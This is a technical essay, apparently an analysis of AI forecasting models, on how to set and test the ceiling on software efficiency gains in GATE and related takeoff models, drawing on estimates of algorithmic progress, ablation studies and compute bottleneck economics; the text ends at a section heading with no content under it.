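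## Estimating the ceiling from past gains

Researchers have been improving AI software for more than a decade, so a modeller can also estimate the ceiling by extrapolating the gains so far. GATE's default of 10^4 matches such an extrapolation. A modeller can also check a ceiling against recent measurements, because it is too low if software has already passed it.

### How to measure a gain

The standard measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the software efficiency of a new version relative to an older one at a given level of performance.

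The most direct way to find this number is to train both versions. Hernandez and Brown did this in 2020 with 15 image-recognition models and found that the compute required to match AlexNet, an influential 2012 network, had fallen 44-fold in seven years. Epoch AI's *Revisiting Algorithmic Progress* points out that the result depends on the target. The software gain looks small for an easy target, which early software could have reached with a little more compute. Nearly all the progress seems to come from software when the target is so hard that early software might never have reached it with any realistic amount of compute.

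Training old software at today's scale is expensive, so most estimates use models that companies have already released. These estimates need each model's training compute, release date and some measure of its capability. One method picks a capability level and plots the smallest training run that had reached it by each date. The slope of the line is the rate of software progress. With few models, the slope can be absurd. According to Epoch AI's 2026 essay, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month after Grok 4's release with roughly a fifth of the compute. Compounded over a year, a fivefold monthly gain is 5^12, or about 244 million-fold.

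Another method fits an equation to many models at once. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) starts from the Chinchilla formula for a model's error in predicting text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters on the right are constants. The paper replaces N and D with effective values that grow exponentially with the year of release. Fitted to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, the equation gives a gain of about three times a year and 22,000 times in total. But the equation assumes that every company has equally good software at any given time. Anson Ho, who led the work and also wrote the essay, now calls that assumption clearly false. One critic estimates that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. A recalculated 95% interval for the yearly gain runs from 1.5 to 64 times.

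### GATE's extrapolation

*GATE* takes a rate of 0.4 OOMs a year, or a factor of 2.5, from this work and a similar study of computer vision. At that rate, efficiency has improved by about 4 OOMs since 2014, and Epoch considers it more likely than not that progress will continue for another 4 OOMs. This extrapolation is the only one of GATE's three arguments that leads to its default ceiling, as the ImageNet calculation gives 10 OOMs and the brain comparison gives 12.

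However, the argument supports a median estimate of the ceiling, not a maximum. If there is a better than even chance of at least 4 more OOMs, the median is 10^4 or higher. A simulation with S_max fixed at 10^4 rules out higher ceilings, which by Epoch's own reasoning are at least as likely as lower ones. GATE's gradual slowdown widens the mismatch, because with a ceiling of 10^4, research that would otherwise produce 4 OOMs of growth produces only 2.5.

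One way to turn the extrapolation into a full range is to assume that the present is a random point in the history of software progress. The share of all progress that has already happened is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 100%. After 4 OOMs, the chance that at least m more remain is

4 / (4 + m)

This gives a 50% chance of at least 4 more OOMs, 33% of at least 8 and 20% of at least 16. It also gives a 30% chance that the ceiling is less than 50 times the current level. The assumption is crude, but it shows how little we can infer from past gains about the distance to a limit.

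The past total is uncertain too. Epoch AI gives an 80% interval of 0.244 to 0.775 OOMs a year for computer vision, so ten years of progress could have brought 2.4 to 7.8 OOMs. GATE is also inconsistent about the rate, using 0.4 OOMs a year to set the ceiling but starting the simulation with software growing at 0.3.

### How fast software is improving now

Newer estimates are higher. They also measure capability differently, because most benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) become too easy within a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine 38 benchmarks into a single scale. Their equation for a model's score on a benchmark is

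score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-curve from 0 to 100%, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The researchers fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests.

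With capability on one scale, they could estimate how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level had fallen. The table in Epoch AI's essay lists their main result as a sixfold reduction per year, with intervals from 2 to 50 across different families of models. A simpler regression gave a 20-fold reduction per year, and direct observation gave a central estimate of tenfold, with individual values from 2 to 400.

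*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measures how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Using models from 2023 to 2025, Scher plotted the smallest training run that had reached each of a series of levels on an index of benchmark scores over time. At the median slope, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year. An average of the slopes, using weights he chose himself, gave 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

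The higher figure depends heavily on one capability level, whose line covers less than seven months and rises at a rate of 30,000 times a year. Leaving that level out lowers the weighted average from 57 to about 25 but hardly changes the median. Scher forecast a gain of 20 times for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

In the discussion of Scher's post, one reader suspected that two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, explained the result. Scher removed both and still got a median of 16 and a weighted average of 44, and the reader withdrew the claim. The reader expected the compute needed to reach one high score to fall about 13-fold over the next year, but thought such figures overstate real progress, because later models may be better tuned to the benchmarks and because many generate longer reasoning before they answer, which shifts some of the compute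 from training to inference.

Other forecasters also estimate rates above three times a year. Eli Lifland's best guess, in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, is 6.3 times a year. Epoch's latest figure is still its guess of ten times a year.

These figures all concern training. For running AI, *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark performance has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It attributes a factor of about 3 a year to software, after restricting the data to open models to limit the effect of competition on prices and dividing by the fall in hardware prices. GATE uses one S for both training and running AI, so entering a training rate of 10 or 16 would probably make AI workers cheaper too quickly.

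### Ceilings and the gains since January 2025

Some of the software efficiency gains that GATE's ceiling allowed at the start of 2025 have already happened. The next table applies each rate from that date, with no slowdown. The third column covers the 1.9 years to late November 2026.

| Gain per year | Source | Gain after 1.9 years | Passes 50 | OOMs left below 10^4 | Reaches 10^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
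| 3 times | *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | 8 | Mid-2028 | 3.1 | 2033 |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues | 30 | March 2027 | 2.5 | Early 2030 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 79 | September 2026 | 2.1 | Start of 2029 |
| 16 times | Scher, median | 190 | May 2026 | 1.7 | Spring 2028 |
| 60 times | Scher, weighted average | 2,400 | December 2025 | 0.6 | Spring 2027 |

If software efficiency grows by a factor of ten or more each year, the total gain has already passed 50, the bottom of GATE's range. At a factor of six a year, it will reach 50 in early 2027. Anyone who accepts these recent estimates should therefore stop using the lowest ceilings. The total gain is still below 10^4 even at the fastest rate, but at a factor of 16 a year it would reach that level in spring 2028.

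Some of the measured gain may not belong in S, though. Developers often use distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. In an example from Epoch AI's essay, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capability of the larger model BERT and took 3% of the training compute. That is a 33-fold gain at fixed capability, leaving out the compute used to train BERT. But it doesn't give a developer with BERT's full compute budget a better model than BERT. The training runs in GATE are meant to reach new capabilities, and distillation helps much less with that. Reasoning for longer also raises benchmark scores, and GATE accounts for that separately.

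GATE's slowdown is another possible test of the ceiling. Suppose software was improving sixfold a year at the start of 2025. Under GATE's rule, the rate would have fallen by late November 2026 to about 3.5 times a year if the ceiling is 10^4, or about 2.1 times a year if it is 50. The interval around the sixfold estimate runs from 2 to 50 times a year and includes all three rates, so current measurements are too imprecise to detect either slowdown.

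Repeating GATE's extrapolation at the later date gives a higher ceiling. If software efficiency has gained another 1.9 OOMs since January 2025, the past total is 5.9 OOMs instead of 4. Expecting future gains to match that total would put the median ceiling 7.8 OOMs above the level at the start of 2025. If efficiency had instead tripled each year, the same calculation would give 5.8 OOMs. Faster progress therefore reaches a fixed ceiling sooner, but it also raises the ceiling that the extrapolation supports.

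### The case for a low ceiling

All these extrapolations assume that past gains came from a flow of discoveries that could continue. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the discoveries that produced the 22,000-fold gain, but couldn't account for most of it in small models.

They began with ablation experiments, changing one component of a model at a time and measuring the effect. They trained small Transformers with older and newer versions of five components, including the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and the method of encoding each word's position in the text. For each version, they measured the compute needed to reach a fixed error on new text. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

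The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, gave 21.7 times, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues then multiplied the 7.9 by published estimates for three improvements they hadn't tested: better data (3 times), better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6 times), and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token (2 times). The result was 76 times, far short of 22,000.

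To see whether scale could explain the gap, they trained an LSTM, a modern Transformer, and a "retro" Transformer without most of the improvements made since 2017, each at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. The two Transformers improved with compute at almost the same rate, so the later improvements reduced the compute needed by about the same factor at every size tested. The LSTM improved more slowly. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

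They also calculated the effect of the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data, which replaced a 2020 rule by Kaplan and colleagues that favoured larger models and less data. The two rules perform about equally well in small runs but diverge in large ones. They then extrapolated all the effects to the training runs of 2023, at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and got the following breakdown.

| Change | Gain | OOMs |
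|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 times | 2.5 |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 times | 0.6 |
| Gains that don't depend on scale | 2.6 times | 0.4 |
| Total | About 3,360 times | 3.5 |

Two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the total in OOMs. This weakens GATE's extrapolation, since two large discoveries in about a decade don't establish a steady rate of 0.4 OOMs a year. If researchers find nothing comparable to the Transformer, other kinds of improvement would take a very long time to add up to 4 OOMs.

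Measured gains also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of mixture-of-experts Transformers in ever larger runs grows about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a constant two times that of ordinary Transformers. GATE's S starts at 1 with the software of 2025, which already includes the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule. If developers invented nothing new and only scaled up training runs, S should stay at 1 even while efficiency relative to the LSTM kept rising. The 4 OOMs since 2014 are measured against much older software, so they don't translate directly into 4 more OOMs from 2025.

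Steven Byrnes (2026) draws on these experiments in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, have raised training efficiency less than tenfold, or by about 30% a year. He puts engineering work, such as keeping chips busy and storing numbers with fewer bits, in a separate category and argues that these gains always run out. For example, a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time, and a number can't take up less than one bit.

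Published figures show how close the first of these limits is. A commenter, who said an AI model had written most of the comment, listed large training runs from 2019 to 2025 that used between 30% and 55% of their chips' theoretical capacity. The most recent, Llama 4, used 39%, so using all of it would multiply efficiency by 2.6. Much of the engineering only keeps this share from falling as companies connect more chips.

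Byrnes suspects that some faster estimates of software progress, which include a figure of around fourfold a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, count such work twice. Suppose a company adds chips, the share of capacity in use falls from 60% to 40%, and engineers then restore it to 60%. Recording a 1.5-fold software gain and also counting the new chips at their full value would count the same improvement twice, because the full value already assumes 60% use.

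As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2. It costs about $73 to train, a 600-fold fall from the roughly $43,000 that GPT-2 cost seven years earlier. He guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, engineering 2.5 and better data 8. Without the hardware, the gain is 100-fold, or 1.9 times a year. That is well below the recent estimates, but it covers one small model, and Byrnes stresses that he is not an expert on training language models.

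His argument is also about language models, not AI in general. He expects a different kind of AI to replace them eventually and to need very little training compute. A modeller who agrees with him on both points would set a low ceiling for today's approach and a high one for all software.

### Data, post-training and untested algorithms

Epoch AI's essay says that scale-dependent gains probably matter a lot but probably don't explain everything. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so applying their results to the largest runs means extrapolating over about five OOMs. Capabilities also improved during the year before the essay without much growth in training compute. Progress should have slowed if it came mostly from using old discoveries at larger scale. The essay says better data is a more likely explanation.

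The ablation experiments didn't test data, which is their largest gap. AI companies spend billions of dollars on human experts, practice tasks and synthetic text. This presumably produces some gain, but its size is unclear. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison with a claimed tenfold gain for its own dataset, while most older web datasets are within a factor of three of each other.

It is hard to separate the effects of data from those of algorithms, as a disagreement about one model shows. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched two models from 2023 on a test of common sense with about a tenth of the compute, and took this as evidence of algorithms missing from the ablations. Byrnes replied that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books. Who is right matters for a ceiling on algorithms alone, but not for a ceiling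 on all software gains, because better data also counts towards S.

Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, adds to these gains. Epoch's essay lists an estimate that the improvement from the first reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times as much training compute on some tests, though the models cost more to run. Prediction error leaves out most of the gain from post-training and part of the gain from data. That may be one reason estimates based on benchmarks are higher than the older figure of three times a year.

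The experiments also cover few algorithms. The commenter who raised Gopher counted more than 40 innovations in recent models, compared with six in the ablations. One of those recent innovations, an optimizer called Muon, may be worth a factor of two by itself. Gundlach replied that the paper is meant only to explain progress from 2012 to the first half of 2023, and agreed that several later innovations are important. The paper is therefore weak evidence about how fast algorithms have improved since GATE's baseline.

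Finally, the paper may have missed some scale-dependent gains. It treats the advantage of mixture-of-experts models as a constant factor of two. Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage grows with compute, reaching 7 times at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20 times at 10^20 FLOP in the other. Replacing the factor of two with seven would raise the total for 2023 from 3,360 to about 11,800, and the unexplained part of the 22,000-fold gain would shrink from 6.5 times to 1.9 times. But the scale-dependent share of the total would rise from 88% to about 97%, so more of the measured progress would be attributed to growing training runs.

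Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found a similar pattern in experiments with two sizes of a small language model. Combining improvements that work at any scale made training up to 3.5 times as efficient. Those they expected to depend on scale made the smaller model worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger one. From the original Transformer paper, they estimate that the Transformer gave an efficiency gain of 20 to 50 times when it appeared, somewhat less than the 77 times that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate for 2017.

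### What changes when hardware is fixed

During a software intelligence explosion, developers can't make old discoveries more valuable by using them in larger runs. The breakdown by Gundlach and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much larger runs added in the past. The modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 77 times at the scale of 2017 and about 1,700 times at the scale of 2023. The second figure is their total without the factor of two for mixture-of-experts. Larger training runs therefore multiplied the advantage by about 22, or 1.3 OOMs, with no change in the algorithms.

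Forethought compares the two situations using figures from an earlier version of the paper. With training runs growing as they did, software efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025. If runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, it would have risen 155-fold, and the average doubling time would have been 13 months instead of 7. Most of the 155-fold gain would still have come from replacing the LSTM.

Training runs keep getting larger in GATE, so it is reasonable to use an estimate of past progress that includes the effect of scale, provided the runs continue to grow at a similar pace. That estimate is too high for a model that holds hardware fixed. Applying GATE's reasoning to the 155-fold gain would suggest another 2.2 OOMs instead of 4.

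The returns to software research, r, need a similar correction. Estimates of r attribute all past software gains to researchers, including those that came from larger runs. Epoch AI's essay argues that this makes r look too high. It also says that many estimates assume threefold progress a year, and that assuming tenfold progress instead would increase r several-fold, so the net effect is unclear.

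Scale dependence can also support a higher ceiling. Forethought argues that each increase in compute may make a new set of algorithms worth using, and that the number found at one scale is weak evidence of how many exist at the next. An explosion that began after training runs had reached 10^32 FLOP might yield improvements that nobody could use at 10^27. Finding them also takes large runs. A review summarized in Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* concludes that developers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest past advances.

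If software gains depend on scale, a ceiling for fixed hardware depends on how large training runs are when hardware stops growing. Between 2017 and 2023, the compute used for notable models grew by about 3.7 OOMs, and the Transformer's extrapolated advantage grew by 0.36 OOMs for each OOM of compute. A future algorithm whose advantage grew at the same rate would be worth 1.8 OOMs more in a run of 10^32 FLOP than in a run of 10^27. So a modeller who holds hardware fixed should state the size of the training runs along with the ceiling.

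## Separating the ceiling from other limits on progress

If hardware stops growing, software progress may become very slow long before software reaches its ceiling, because researchers lack the chips to test their ideas. Lowering S_max to represent this slowdown would imply that software could never improve beyond the lower ceiling, which is a much stronger claim than that progress would be slow. If the model already includes the chip shortage, lowering S_max would also count its effect twice.

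### Level, speed and difficulty

Take Davidson and Houlden's growth equation without its ceiling, dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β), and suppose a shortage of chips keeps research input, R, constant. The solution is then

S = (1 + β × g × t)^(1/β)

where g is the growth rate at the start and β, as before, reflects how quickly improvements get harder to find. With a β of 0.25, their median, and software that at first doubles every three months, S reaches about 8 after one year, 400 after five and 4,000 after ten. Growth slows because improvements get harder to find, but it never stops. With enough extra chips to double the speed of research, software would reach 4,000 in five years. Under a ceiling of 100, it would never get there, however many chips the developer bought.

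A shortage of research input limits how fast software efficiency improves, β makes each further gain harder, and only S_max limits the level it can reach. *GATE* also represents these three limits separately, using research spending, φ and S_max. It doesn't distinguish researchers from experiments, so the way to model scarce experiments holding research back is to lower λ, the effect of extra research spending, rather than S_max.

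### The compute bottleneck

AI research takes labour, to think of improvements and write the code, and compute, to test them in experiments. During a software intelligence explosion, only the labour grows. Economists usually model how two such inputs combine with a constant-elasticity production function:

R = (α × L^ρ + (1 − α) × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is labour and C is compute for experiments, each relative to its starting level. α is the weight of labour, and ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. At an elasticity of 1 (ρ = 0), the function becomes L^α × C^(1−α), the form in the Forethought model.

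To find the largest possible speed-up, hold C at 1 and let L grow without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to zero, which leaves

R_max = (1 − α)^(1/ρ)

With equal weights, this maximum is 0.5^(1/ρ), or 32 times at ρ = −0.2 and about 6 times at ρ = −0.4. If ρ is zero or positive, there is no maximum. The table shows how much research input rises with more labour at equal weights. Under Davidson and Houlden's definition, full automation multiplies labour by 900.

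| ρ | Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 900 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 30 | No maximum |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Software progress speeds up by less than this if researchers partly duplicate each other's work. With λ at 0.6, the maximum speed-up falls to 8x at ρ = −0.2 and 2.8x at ρ = −0.4.

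The maximum research input also depends on the weights given to researchers and compute. If companies minimize their costs, each input's weight equals its share of spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Giving compute the other two thirds would lower the maximum from 32 to 7.6 at ρ = −0.2, and from 5.7 to 2.8 at ρ = −0.4.

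Labour can't be unlimited, because AI systems doing research run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues therefore list the compute for running AI as a separate possible bottleneck. They quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Would acceleration end within one order of magnitude?

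Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that compute would stop a software-only acceleration early. They think such an acceleration would be about as likely as not if research needed only researchers. But among the software fields they compare, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each around 3–4x a year, which suggests that experiments matter.

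Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate of how well labour can replace compute in AI research, so they use one from US manufacturing, where a 2014 study put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. They say that an elasticity this low would end any software-only singularity before efficiency had improved tenfold. They admit that their evidence is weak and that the elasticity in AI research could be 1 or more, but they think this is unlikely.

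At an elasticity of 0.7, ρ is −0.43 and unlimited labour raises research input only fivefold. The point at which acceleration ends also depends on r, the returns to research. With equal starting weights, an extra 1% of labour raises research input by L^ρ / (L^ρ + 1) percent, where L is labour relative to its starting level. This percentage starts at 0.5 and falls as labour grows, and progress accelerates only while it is above 0.5/r. At Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2, acceleration ends after software has improved 2.2-fold, which is less than one order of magnitude. At an r of 2.5, it would last until software had improved 25-fold. But if automation first multiplies labour by 900, an extra 1% of labour adds only 0.05% to research input, and progress slows from then on unless r is above about 10.

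The claim therefore mostly holds if the elasticity is 0.7, but it is about when acceleration ends, and progress continues after that. Suppose again that r is at its median, with software efficiency initially doubling every three months and no initial jump in labour. Growth stops accelerating within the first few months, but software still becomes ten times as efficient after ten months, 100 times after 22 months and 10,000 times after about six years. Modelling the claim as a hard stop at S_max = 10 would end all progress after ten months and miss the next three OOMs.

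Davidson and Houlden disagree with the claim itself and expect the acceleration to last for at least several orders of magnitude. They assume an elasticity of 1, which they call an important assumption. They partly rely on a survey in which five AI researchers estimated how much AI progress would speed up with 900 times the research labour. The answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5, which Davidson and Houlden convert to a tenfold speed-up for software alone. An elasticity of 0.7 with equal weights would allow at most a fivefold speed-up. In interviews for the *AI 2027* scenario, researchers thought that having a tenth of the compute would slow them by 40%. With equal weights, even an elasticity of 1 predicts a 68% slowdown, so those researchers apparently consider compute less important than the formula implies, though they were guessing about conditions they hadn't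 worked in.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) adds that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. In the formula, C would then grow along with S, and the maximum would disappear. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu point out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that better algorithms don't increase the number of experiments if each one has to be nearly as large as the best current model, because they make that model larger in effective compute by the same factor. If the chips could run ten such experiments a year before the software improved, they can still run only ten afterward.

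The disagreement is largely about whether small experiments can reveal what will work in large models. Davidson and Houlden argue that even if small experiments can't, holding the number of near-frontier experiments fixed would matter less than it seems. Companies have not been able to run more near-frontier experiments as their compute has grown, because their best models have grown too, but software improved anyway.

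### Estimates for AI research

Whitfill and Wu tried to replace the manufacturing figure with one for AI companies. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with one data point per company per year, 27 in all. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period, and they measured how far companies shifted towards it. They estimated the elasticity at 2.58. At that value, labour replaces compute easily, and the effect of adding more labour has no upper limit.

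They then counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. The cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages because the best models kept growing, yet companies didn't shift towards labour. The estimated elasticity of substitution fell to −0.10. The true value can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour without extra experiments achieves nothing.

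The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, which is a serious problem for the second estimate. Their headcounts also include staff who don't do research. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest an experiment in which AI companies randomly give teams different amounts of labour and compute, perhaps using AI labour to save money. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

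The manufacturing figure is no better a guide, because using it means assuming that the elasticity stays the same while labour grows 900-fold, far outside the range of ordinary business data. Any elasticity from near 0 to above 1 is still defensible. A modeller should therefore vary it directly, because changing S_max can't represent the same uncertainty.

A different elasticity describes how well research tasks can replace each other. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses 0.61, GATE's value, with a range from 0 to 0.83. If people still have to do a share h of the tasks, unlimited AI labour on the rest can raise research output above the human-only level by at most

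h^(−1/(1 − elasticity))

At an elasticity of 0.61, the maximum is about 6 times if people still do half the tasks and 370 times if they do a tenth. In the latter case, it ranges from 10 to about 760,000 times over the full range of elasticities. The maximum rises as AI learns to do more of the tasks, so it is not a ceiling on software. The paper also treats this maximum separately from β, the growing difficulty of finding improvements. But the result doesn't help decide between Davidson and the two Epoch authors, because the paper's model leaves out experiment compute.

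### Time to retrain models

Training a leading model can take months. If software efficiency doubles every eleven days and each new model takes 100 days to train, efficiency doubles about nine times before the developer can use those gains in a newly trained system. Davidson considers this objection in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

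Developers can avoid the delay by shortening training runs, as they do in the Forethought model's retraining variant. Suppose software would otherwise have to double five times before progress became twice as fast. If training time also has to halve, software has to double six times, because one doubling is needed to halve the training time, so progress still accelerates but more gradually.

In the Forethought model, the estimated chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one year is 57% with retraining and 56% without. For at least ten years of progress in one year, the chances are 19% and 17%. Retraining doesn't lower these chances because it makes both the acceleration and the slowdown gentler. When progress slows, developers can let training runs get longer again.

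A spreadsheet model in the same research note gives a larger delay than Davidson's theoretical analysis, because that analysis assumes developers have already shortened their training runs by the time the explosion begins. In the spreadsheet model, if the initial training run lasts 100 days, the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and more than ten months unless the other inputs are very extreme. With an initial run of 30 days, it takes about twice as long, and more than seven months.

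None of this limits how efficient software can become. Cutting a run from 100 days to 12.5 days on the same chips reduces its physical compute by a factor of eight, or 0.9 OOMs. A modeller can represent that by lowering the physical compute in each training run. Subtracting 0.9 OOMs from the ceiling would be wrong, because the developer could recover that compute by training for longer.

### Limits on data

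A shortage of data could also hold AI back. Forethought considers the objection that AI would need millions of examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect, but finds it unconvincing. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* puts much more weight on real-world data and experimental compute as bottlenecks. For example, an AI that sets prices for a shop may have to wait to see how customers react.

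Data are harder to classify than chips because better data also count as better software. If AI can write useful training material on existing chips, the gain counts towards S. If developers have to collect data from the outside world, a shortage of data limits how soon AI can learn a task. Algorithms that learn from fewer examples would ease that shortage, and they also count towards S.

The data shortage may affect some abilities much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues describe AI that rapidly gets better at improving algorithms, where it can easily check its results, while its broader economic abilities lag for lack of data. Software efficiency would then keep rising without producing AI that can do every job. A modeller should represent this in the relationship between effective compute and ability, for instance by setting a higher training requirement for tasks that lack data.

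### A test for double counting

Some bottlenecks look like ceilings. Cunningham and colleagues consider an algorithm with two necessary parts, where AI can help improve only one. If each part takes half the compute, even reducing that part's compute to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Progress then stalls, but research on the other part could restart it. They distinguish this bottleneck from a "low ceiling", such as the limit on how much of a chip's capacity code can use.

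For each reason to expect a stall, a modeller can ask whether more compute, time or data would lift the limit. If so, that limit is not the software ceiling. The compute question should assume that the main training run stays the same size, because a larger run can raise the ceiling itself when gains depend on scale.

| Limit | What would lift it | Where it belongs in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Too few chips for experiments | More compute | Research input |
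| Research tasks that only people can do | More staff, or time for AI to learn the tasks | Research input |
| Improvements that get harder to find | More research or more time | β or φ |
| Long training runs | More compute or more time | Physical compute per run |
| Too little real-world data | More data and time to collect them | Relationship between effective compute and ability |
| No better software exists | None of these | S_max |

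The Forethought model already makes several allowances for fixed hardware. Davidson and Houlden lower r from about 4 to 3 because compute for experiments stops growing, and then from 3 to 1.7 because researchers can no longer look for algorithms that work only at larger scales. Some of the estimates behind their initial speed-up also allow for scarce compute. A user who then cuts the ceiling from 11 OOMs to 6 because experiments are scarce counts that scarcity twice. If the user thinks these allowances are too small, the inputs to change are r and the initial speed-up.

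## Measuring how much the forecast depends on the ceiling

Forecasters use these models to estimate when AI will be able to do all tasks, and how far and how fast it will progress after that. The ceiling can have little effect on the estimated date but a large effect on the estimated progress afterward.

Software only has to improve by a certain amount to meet a training requirement, and more chips can make up for any shortfall. A ceiling far above that amount may hardly change the date when the requirement is met. In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips is fixed, so nothing can make up for a limit on software, and the ceiling determines how much total progress is possible.

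Both patterns can reverse. The ceiling has a large effect on the date if the training requirement is very high and the supply of chips grows slowly. It has little effect on what follows if the returns to software research, r, are low, because progress then fades long before software gets near the ceiling.

### The compute budget in GATE

In GATE, AI can do every task once the largest training run reaches the training requirement, which is 10^36.5 effective FLOP by default. The largest run at the start of the simulation is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 10^25.7, which leaves a gap of 10.8 orders of magnitude.

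Letting AI compute for longer on each task can cover part of the gap. *GATE* calculates the effective size of a training run as

C_T × ι^(1/m)

C_T is the effective compute used in training, ι is how many times more compute the AI may use while working, and m is the number of OOMs of running compute that replace one OOM of training compute. With the defaults of 10^5 for ι and 2 for m, extra running compute covers up to 2.5 OOMs. Software and physical training compute must supply the other 8.3 OOMs.

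The next table shows how much must still come from physical compute if software reaches its ceiling. The last column is the price of enough chips to do the run in one year, at the 10^18 FLOP per year per dollar that *GATE* gives for small purchases of H100s.

| Software ceiling | OOMs that physical compute must supply | Physical size of the run, FLOP | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.6 | 2 × 10^32 | $200 trillion |
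| 10^4 | 4.3 | 10^30 | $1 trillion |
| 10^8 | 0.3 | 10^26 | $100 million |

Under the lowest ceiling, the chips would cost two years of world output, which is about $100 trillion a year. A planner would have to wait for better hardware, which in GATE can improve by up to 5 OOMs by default. Under the highest ceiling, the final run needs only twice the physical compute of the first.

These amounts of physical compute are minimums, because under GATE's rule software never quite reaches its ceiling. GATE also treats training as one continuous run that grows over time, so compute added in early years counts at the lower software efficiency of those years. Large clusters also cost more per FLOP than single chips, because they need cooling, power and fast connections.

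The allowance for longer computation should be tested separately. *GATE* cites evidence that m is between 1 and 2. If m is 1, the same 10^5 would cover 5 OOMs instead of 2.5, and physical compute would have to supply only 1.8 OOMs under a ceiling of 10^4. Changing m from 2 to 1 therefore reduces the physical compute needed by as much as raising the ceiling by 2.5 OOMs would.

### A lower training requirement

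The budget is very different if AI is easier to train. Davidson also ran his 2023 simulation with lower training requirements, with a median of about 10^31 FLOP using 2020 algorithms. If software improved by 0.4 OOMs a year until 2025, when GATE starts, that median would fall to about 10^29 FLOP, well below GATE's own range, which begins at 10^33.

The gap is then 3.3 OOMs, and the allowance for longer computation reduces it to 0.8 OOMs, or about a factor of six. Software could supply all of that under any ceiling in GATE's range, even 50. If physical training compute also grew fourfold a year, the simulation would reach the requirement about 11 months after it starts, in late 2025, whichever ceiling the user chose. AI could not do all tasks by then, so either the requirement is too low or the allowance is too large. Without the allowance, software and physical compute have to supply the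 full 3.3 OOMs. Software could still do this alone under a ceiling of 10^4 or 10^8, but a ceiling of 50 would leave 1.6 OOMs for physical compute to supply.

### Turning the budget into dates

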